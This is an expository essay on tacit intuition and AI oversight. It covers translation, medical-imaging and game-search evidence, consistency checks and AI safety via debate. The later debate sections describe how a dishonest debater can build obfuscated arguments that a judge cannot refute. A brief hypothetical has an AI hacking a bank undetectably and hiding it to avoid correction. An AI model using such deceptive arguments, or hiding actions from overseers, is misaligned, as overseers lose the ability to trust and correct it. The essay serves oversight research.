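A grammar book contains both stated rules and example sentences, so an experimenter can test them separately. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, using a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from their model's training data. An earlier study had suggested that a model could learn to translate Kalamang by reading the book. Aycock and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book and scored its translations of 100 sentences by their overlap with reference translations.

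| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences with translations | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| All examples and word pairs, as laid out in the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text. Compared with the best-performing set of examples for each direction, the whole book scored 0.7 points higher for translation into Kalamang and 0.3 lower for translation into English. But compared with the examples as the book lays them out, adding the explanations raised the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points.

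Adding glosses to the sentences raised the score for translating into Kalamang by 7.1 points, which also complicates the result. A gloss is a small piece of explicit analysis that labels each part of a sentence with its meaning and its grammatical role, such as "object" or "third person singular". The comparison can't show whether the grammatical labels helped or only the word meanings did.

When the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, a prompt listing grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, did up to 3% better than the example sentences and 8% better than the whole book. Stated rules helped the model judge grammar, but for translation it mostly needed examples, as Dai's argument would suggest. However, the book was written for linguists rather than learners, and a stronger model than this 2024 one might use it better.

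### Knowing what a user wants

Dai's larger worry was about requests to an AI system. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that an overseer also relies on knowledge they can't state when working out what a user means. They draw on a lifetime's sense of what people are like, a way of picturing the particular user, and judgment about how to balance the request against the user's values. If the overseer, like a translator, can apply this knowledge only to whole situations, then splitting the request into parts will lose it. The overseer will then read requests too literally and misread an ambiguous one without noticing the ambiguity.

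Learning from outside sources doesn't obviously help. Dai asks what a group of literal-minded helpers would add to ordinary machine learning from the same sources. The safety problem also returns. Giving an outside expert a question in large pieces might corrupt the expert, and using small pieces again leaves out what the expert can't articulate. If the helpers can't use their own intuitions, they act as "human transistors" in a computation that a programmer could write directly. Christiano replied that amplification could turn a correct but exponentially slow procedure into a competitive system.

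Part of the dispute was over the word "corrigible", which Dai took to mean roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. He imagined an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank undetectably because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. Dai later added a note that he had used the word differently from Christiano.

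That leaves the problem of competence. Christiano called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that stays corrigible and gets better at modelling users as it is amplified, but he didn't claim to have found one. Dai thought that until a system could model users about as well as people do, it would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano wasn't convinced that such a system would be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one part of what makes an assistant safe.

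### Predicting a molecule without the physics

In another exchange, Dai asked how copies of a person would predict some property of a molecule. If the person knows quantum mechanics, one subtask is to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder for a machine to learn than predicting the property. Otherwise, the copies first have to invent quantum mechanics.

Christiano replied that the copies need to find whatever structure lets an ordinary learning system make the prediction, and don't have to do quantum mechanics. Sometimes, he said, this will be an opaque "heuristic without internal structure that happens to work", and its users will then need an argument that it is safe. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't just train a separate model on measurements and let the copies consult it. Christiano said it could end up that way, but he expected more natural ways of combining the two.

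Chemists can, at least in principle, derive a molecule's property from physics, even if the predictor never used that derivation, whereas translators have no comparable equations. A chemist can check one prediction by calculation or experiment and still not know how the predictor works.

Christiano thought the main danger would be a heuristic that pursues its own goals, and that such a heuristic would need some internal structure that an overseer could find. The giant lookup table is a difficult case for this hope because it has no planning inside it to find.

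### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Medical networks can make judgments that experts can't make at all, whereas in translation people at least share the intuition they can't explain. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about patients from photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, which used patients from the Kumejima study, reports that the network estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97.

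Here, AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Some later papers mistakenly treat it as the share of correct answers.

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), a letter about another team's paper, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained a model on 175,825 photographs for *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the model's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The photographs do contain information about sex, but some of what the model learned did not carry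 over to those from elsewhere.

Attempts to explain the judgment have made partial progress. Researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Korot and colleagues identified the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, as the important region, while another team identified the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the maps for diabetic women highlighted the area around the fovea, and those for diabetic men the optic disc and outer blood vessels. These differences could come from the networks, the patients or the maps. A saliency map also does not identify which features within a highlighted region affect the output.

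In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), researchers trained a network on 4,746 retinal images and used explanation tools to form hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They then measured the relevant properties in 400 images they had kept apart and found significant differences. This turns an unexplained judgment into claims that an eye doctor can check by measurement. Candidate features in *Futuristic Variations and Analysis in Fundus Images Corresponding to Biological Traits* (2023) include the angles of the blood vessels and the path of the retinal arteries.

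But a significant difference between the average man and the average woman may be too small to predict an individual's sex well, and the network may not use it. To explain an AUC of 0.97, researchers would need measured features that predict sex about as accurately, or evidence that changing those features changes the network's output. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* describes a "fundus sex index" that researchers working with the Kumejima patients built from measured properties of the photographs. In their later paper on hypertension and smoking, they still call the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

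### Race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The paper treats race as a social, political and legal construct, so there was no reason to expect a single anatomical sign of it. Radiologists generally believed the task was almost impossible. On images from hospitals outside the training data, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

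The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the image networks. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

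Degrading the images didn't isolate the signal either. The networks still did well when a filter left only fine texture and people could make out no anatomy. When another filter left only coarse structure, they did well until the blurring was severe. They predicted slightly better than chance even from images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. When the researchers divided chest X-rays into nine squares, the networks usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image.

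These tests count against a short description of the form "look at this spot", but they don't rule out every short description, because a simple property of the whole image, such as its texture, would show up in every square. The tests of body build and disease covered only what the records contained. Body-mass index is one number, and an X-ray shows much more about a person's shape. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine still worked, which makes differences in equipment a less likely explanation. But for two of the main datasets, Gichoya and colleagues say only that staff "presumably" imaged patients the same way regardless of race.

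One earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays found an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect its training method caused the low score, but they couldn't get the data to check. In 2022 they couldn't name a specific image feature that accounted for their own result.

"AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging" (2022) reports that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do, and describes this as a serious risk for medical AI. A network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut, and a radiologist couldn't notice this by looking at the images. Hospitals can compare the network's error rates across groups of patients, which would reveal unequal treatment but not what in the image led to it.

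## What it costs to replace learned evaluation with explicit search

Anyone with enough time can use the rules of a board game to work out who is winning, without any feeling for the position, whereas no set of rules lets a radiologist derive a patient's race from an X-ray. Zhu relied on this feature of board games when he wrote that copies of a person could handle Go by searching the moves. The time they would need can be calculated, and programs that can play both with and without a search show how much of that time a learned evaluation saves.

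### Counting the tree

Minimax search scores each position by the result of best play from both sides. At the end of a game, the rules determine the score, say 1 if White has won, −1 if Black has won and 0 for a draw. The search then works backwards, giving a position with White to move the highest score among the positions White can reach, and a position with Black to move the lowest score among those Black can reach. Someone who knows only the rules can check every step.

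If each player has b legal moves at every turn and the search looks d moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, it reaches b^d positions. In Go, b is around 250. Looking four moves ahead takes

250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion

positions. A person who examined one per second would need 124 years. A whole game of 150 moves would take about 10³⁶⁰ positions.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer while skipping moves that can't affect it. Suppose White has worked out that move A is worth 0.2. The search turns to move B, and the first Black reply it tries leads to −0.3. Black can do at least that well, so B is worth −0.3 or less to White. That is worse than A, so the search can skip the other 249 replies.

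Pruning saves the most when the search always tries the best move first. It then has to establish only two things. To show that White can get at least the stated score, it needs one good move at each of White's turns and every possible reply by Black, which comes to 1 × 250 × 1 × 250 = 62,500 final positions. To show that White can't get more, it needs every White move and one good reply to each, which makes another 62,500. One position belongs to both sets, so the total is

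250² + 250² − 1 = 124,999.

Our patient person could examine these in about 35 hours. If the search tries moves in random order, it needs very roughly b^(3d/4) positions, or 15.6 million here, so good ordering reduces the number by a factor of about 125 even at this small depth. But even with perfect ordering, pruning only halves the exponent, so the 150-move game still needs about 10¹⁸⁰ positions.

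### Knowing where to look first

The figure of 124,999 assumes that the best move in every position is known in advance, but finding that move is the purpose of the search. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, and the best programs learned how to do this. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the original AlphaGo used one network to narrow its search to probable moves and another to help score positions. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, uses the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero, so its network learns which moves to search first from the move counts of past searches.

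Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical formula for this. At position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average result of the move so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, and P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to it. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts visits to the move, and Braun sets c to 1.5 in training. After 100 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 7.5, which guarantees the search will try it soon. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.015. After 10,000 visits, that bonus is still only 0.15, and the search may never try the move.

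In alpha-beta search, a bad guess about move ordering wastes time but can't change the answer, because the search skips a move only after proving it irrelevant. In AlphaGo Zero's kind of search, which runs a fixed number of simulations, a bad guess can leave the winning move unexamined. Writing out this kind of search therefore gives reasons for preferring the chosen move to the others it examined, but the only reason for ignoring the rest is a number that the network learned.

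### What search adds to a first impression

Game programmers measure strength in Elo ratings, where the difference D between two players predicts the stronger one's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. Ratings from different tournaments aren't comparable, but differences within one are.

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with and without search. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The network was therefore already a very strong player without search, but the gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 against it beating the full program. The search was tiny compared with the full tree. An earlier, smaller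 version ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations, while a full search just four moves deep would cover 3.9 billion positions.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a chess search into a network as completely as they could. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, score every legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. In a tournament between programs, the network's rating was 2,299, about 400 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training scores.

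The same tournament included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela. One played the network's most probable move, one scored the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best score, and one ran 400 simulations.

| | Most probable move | Best score one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

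Even one move of lookahead helps, and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) still describes it as better than predicting moves directly.

Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play grandmaster-level because it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the term goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run high, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The only games Miłosz and colleagues know of outside online play are five, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), that a searchless Leela network won against a player rated just over 2,100. Ruoss's network also had some help from search. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played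 whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

A newer network, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained in *Chessformer*, rates 2,374 when it picks a move directly, using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move. Ruoss's network needs 427 billion to reach 2,299. Scoring every legal move raises the newer network's rating to 2,466 but takes about twenty times the computation. Putting the network into the full Leela program raised that program's rating by more than 100 points, so the better intuition strengthened the search rather than making it redundant.

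Braun's results show the diminishing returns of search. He trained a small chess network for two and a half days, on games that took roughly 100 billion simulations, then tested it with different amounts of search. He also trained a "student" with one-thirteenth as many parameters on stored positions from the larger network's games.

| Searches per move | Main network | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,658 | not reported |
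| 100 | 2,456 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not reported |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The first hundred searches added about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase added only 137. The student with 100,000 searches was no stronger than the main network with 1,000. A weaker evaluation can therefore require a hundred times as much search, and running the student doesn't take anywhere near a hundred times less compute. Each match had only 100 games. Braun also ran more of the work in parallel in the deeper searches, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

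Part of the loss without search comes from how these networks learn. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the number of times a search tried a move is only a rough guide to what a player who can't search should do. The training positions also come from games played with search, while a network playing without search reaches different positions. They trained a Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved even more on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points.

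Stockfish's evaluation has become harder to read as the program has grown stronger. Early versions searched with an evaluation that people had written by hand, so each score at the end of a branch came with stated reasons. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 instead uses a small, fast network trained on the scores of an earlier version that relied on those human rules. The rules now affect the evaluation only through their influence on the network's weights. Search remains essential to the two leading programs, Stockfish and Leela, which both combine it with a learned evaluation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes an April 2026 rating list with Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444.

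### Paying during training or during play

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by training its network for longer or by letting it search more on each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and tested snapshots on the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, for the same playing strength. At that rate, about 200 times more training would replace the 512-position search with a single evaluation.

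The result surprised Jones, who had thought of computation during play as much cheaper than computation during training and hadn't expected one to replace the other so easily. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up. A developer also has to do the training only once. Suppose training takes T units of compute and the search for one move takes s. Ten times more training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × T/s moves. If training takes as much compute as a million searches, that is nearly ten million moves. Explicit search is therefore the better choice for a question that will be asked only once.

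Language models offer a similar choice. The simplest way to spend more computation on an answer is to ask the model k times. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula for performance to 106 models, which takes in the size of the model, the amount of training text and the number of attempts. A developer who plans on many attempts should train a smaller model on far more text than the usual rule recommends. All of their models had under a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

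Their measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and leaves out the work of recognising which one. That work is small for a program that must pass a test, but for a translation it takes the same judgment that the extra attempts were meant to replace. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that the benefits of training and repeated attempts aren't independent. In its simplified mathematical model, training can make further attempts more productive, and while it does, training should get a larger share of the budget.

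Some language tasks need little written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited models to 32 tokens (pieces of words), too few to write out several steps. They still scored 68% to 95% on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science. Chess is a harder case. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about the game in words, though models have improved quickly since.

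### Checking one move at a time

Finding a mistake in a learned evaluation doesn't always take a full search. Let V(s) be the network's score for position s, from White's point of view. If the scores were perfect, then whenever White is to move,

V(s) = max V(s′),

where s′ runs over the positions White can reach. With Black to move, the same holds with the minimum. Checking this takes one evaluation of the position and one of each successor, or 251 in Go. If a position scores 0.6 and its best successor 0.2, at least one of those scores is wrong.

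Chess programs already use such comparisons for training. Miłosz and colleagues score a position from 0 to 1 for the player about to move, and compute

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

for the move that the network played. If v(s) is 0.60 and the opponent's score after the move is 0.45, then A is −0.05. Either the move was slightly bad or one of the estimates is off. This comparison follows only the move played, whereas the full check looks at all of them.

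If the check passes, we can explain that White is better because White is still better after the knight move and no other move leads to a higher score. This explanation rests on another unexplained score, so someone who wants a fuller one can repeat the check on the next position, and on the one after that. Following one branch to the end of a 150-move game takes only 150 checks. Debate uses this by having two opponents choose the branch.

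How far can a score be from the truth if every check passes? Suppose that no check anywhere is off by more than e, and that the scores of finished games are exact. One move before the end, the error is at most e. Two moves before the end, the position can be off by e on its own check and can inherit another e from its successors, because the maximum of a list can't change by more than the entry that changes most. Continuing backwards, with V* for the true value and d for the largest number of moves left,

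|V(s) − V*(s)| ≤ d × e.

With e = 0.01 and d = 150, the bound is 1.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A position scored at 0 could be won, drawn or lost. Only scores beyond 0.5 in either direction rule out the opposite result. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a lost position could score 0.5 and the score could fall by 0.01 on each move until it reached −1, and no check would find an error larger than 0.01. To guarantee every score to within 0.1, each check would have to be accurate to about 0.0007.

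Errors usually cancel to some extent. If 150 errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically add up to about 0.12. But one network produces all the scores, so its errors in similar positions tend to have the same sign. Taking the maximum also favours moves whose scores are too high.

Nobody can run the check on every position either. If 1,000 random positions all pass, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all positions would fail. If the failures are spread evenly, up to roughly 36% of 150-move games could still contain one, and a single failure can be of any size. Lowering that limit to 1% of games would take about 45,000 checks without a failure.

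The requirement that finished games have exact scores matters in practice. In an earlier version of Braun's system, training left out positions from the late stages of long games, and the program searched those stages less deeply. The network became bad at finishing games it was winning. About 30% of games then hit the length limit, and the program recorded the score from a shallow search as if it were the result. More than a third of the training positions got their scores this way. These less accurate scores made the network even worse at finishing games, so more games went unfinished. The evaluations of a network trained this way can be consistent from one move to the next and still be wrong throughout the game.

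Consistent scores don't guarantee progress, even when they are correct. Ruoss's network gave the top score both to a move that forced checkmate in three and to one that forced it in five. Both moves win, so both scores pass a consistency check. But a player who chooses freely among winning moves at every turn can keep switching plans and eventually blunder, so the program needed Stockfish to finish won games.

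### Short reasons in exponential trees

The number b^d is the amount of work a search does in the worst case, when it examines every position separately. A game with an enormous tree can still have a short explanation.

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to play it, but the second player can always win with a simple rule, which is to take four minus the number the opponent just took, leaving a multiple of four. The one-move check proves this, because every move from a multiple of four leads to a number that isn't a multiple of four, and from any other number some move leads to a multiple of four. This argument covers every position with e = 0, so the error after any number of moves is also zero. An auditor of a neural network has to sample positions because the network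 comes with no such rule to reason about.

In Hex, a short proof of a different kind shows that the first player has a winning strategy from an empty board of any size. The game can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof justifies the verdict but doesn't identify any good moves, so it is useless for playing.

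Learning can also exploit structure that nobody has put into words. Going from an 8 × 8 to a 9 × 9 Hex board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. Jones found that the training needed to match a perfect player grew far more slowly, by about sevenfold with each step in board size. That growth is still exponential, and his agents still used a small search.

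In chess, forcing moves can keep a complete proof short. A proof that White wins needs only one White move at each turn, but it must cover every legal Black reply. If White gives check five times in a row and Black has two legal replies each time, the proof has 2⁵ = 32 lines. In a quiet position with 30 replies at each turn, a proof of the same length would have about 24 million lines.

Computer scientists have proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, any procedure that can decide every position has a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A particular verdict on an ordinary board, such as the chess master's claim that White is better, could still have a short reason.

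## Checking one line of argument instead of the whole search

Two strong Go players can show a novice which side is winning by playing the game out. Suppose player A says that Black is winning a position and player B says that White is. The novice can't assess either claim, and nobody could write out the full tree of 250¹⁵⁰ lines of play. So A plays Black and B plays White from that position. The game ends after about 150 moves, so the novice looks at only about 150 positions, and only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score.

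*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes settling other questions in the same way. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which they state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only whether Bob is right about the passport service, and nobody has to list other considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through, say Hawaii, loses. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's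 points, which keeps the debate on a single branch of the tree of possible arguments.

One branch provides evidence about the whole tree, but not proof. If A blunders away a winning position at move 40, the novice will reach the wrong verdict. The method therefore depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds as an empirical question for each kind of debate.

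Playing to the end can also expose scores that drift too slowly for one-move checks to catch, because the final count shows who won.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. The judge can't count them, so Alice also states how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half again. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can settle the dispute with 30 additions and one test of whether that number is prime.

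Computer scientists call a procedure polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Let H be a polynomial-time judge who reads a question q and a debate and accepts or rejects Alice's answer. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on until H accepts. If Alice makes a single statement and Bob says nothing, this covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

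The theorem depends on several assumptions, and Irving and colleagues discuss how each could fail:

- The judge applies H without error. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may reject a premise that both debaters accept.
- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Real systems have limited computation, and no theory guarantees that training them against each other will lead to perfect play.
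- The question has an exact form that bottoms out in something the judge can check. Even a simulation with random steps causes trouble, because a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible and the outcome is absurdly unlikely.

The paper's one experiment used a perceptual judgment. The judge was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, although the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

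Neither player explained what makes a 4 look like a 4. They only directed the judge's attention, and the judge used its own intuition to identify the digit. Debate can therefore support a perceptual verdict without putting the reasons for it into words, but only if the judge already has some of the relevant intuition.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. Many of the problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to keep debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they had a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement explain it. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a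 fatal error that neither debater can locate.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Fast tests can prove that a number has factors without finding them, so the honest debater knows it has some. The dishonest debater says it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could use that ability to factor the number, which no one knows how to do.

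Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to expose. They give a recipe for building such arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

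1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it is claim 2, and if A is false, it is claim 1. The debater can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is flawed. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the argument was flawed, ten clean checks should lower that only to 49.7%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would need to check 950 steps. If 100 of the steps were flawed, ten checks would find at least one about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make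 it wrong.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments as trees of statements. Less than half of each tree already contained 20 to 30 statements, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a statement to side with the honest debater.

If the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a debater can write out a complete proof that a fast judge can verify, possibly using random checks. Debate reaches PSPACE only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

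### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

The honest debater in the RSA example knows that the conclusion is false independently of any of the opponent's steps. Expert intuition often works like this. An experienced physicist may be sure of the answer to an iceberg problem because of experience with hundreds of similar problems, but that doesn't enable the physicist to judge step 412 of someone else's argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson.

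The honest debater could try to argue that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious, and a reader commenting on the post suggested a separate debate about that. The reply was that the suspicion may itself be an intuition, a sense from past problems that one approach "feels cleaner" than another. The judge can't check that feeling. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data, and according to the same reply, debate probably works poorly for the second kind.

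Irving and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues could only say that this works when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition.

### Writing everything out

One reply is to keep the honest side's work feasible. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps to win, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols of this kind that replace the two debaters with one system that proves its answers.

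Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out the full argument in steps that a person can judge. For example, a system that wrote a computer program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be impossibly long even when the system's own reasoning is short. If the system takes 10,000 steps and the length of the human-readable version grows with the cube of that number, the written argument would take a trillion steps. A judgment learned from examples may have no human-readable version.

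### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the honest debater to find the false step. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a probability that is wrong. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
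2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from those probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and a fixed rule works out whether the original claim follows. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.
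5. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining statement, and the score compares Bob's probability with that judgment.

The stakes rise every round, so a debater can't profit from early lies that later rounds expose.

Suppose Alice uses the recipe for a false claim F. Bob gives A and "if A, then F" a 50% chance each of being false, and no chance of both being true. These numbers agree with his low probability for F, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Neither of them can tell which half is false, so Alice picks one blindly. After ten rounds, Bob correctly gives the remaining statement a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, so he has beaten the argument without finding its flaw.

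Unfortunately, Bob can treat a correct argument in the same way. If Alice gives a sound proof with 1,000 steps, he can say that exactly one step is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the one. He rejects a true conclusion while being almost right about every step, so Alice can earn very little by challenging any of them. To exclude this, honest arguments have to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,

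P(the verdict on the main claim is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

The 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 400 of 600 do so, at least 100 of those must be wrong before the majority disappears. If those errors are spread evenly, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

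Without stability, the protocol can reject true conclusions, but it still defeats false arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who joined later found and corrected the error.

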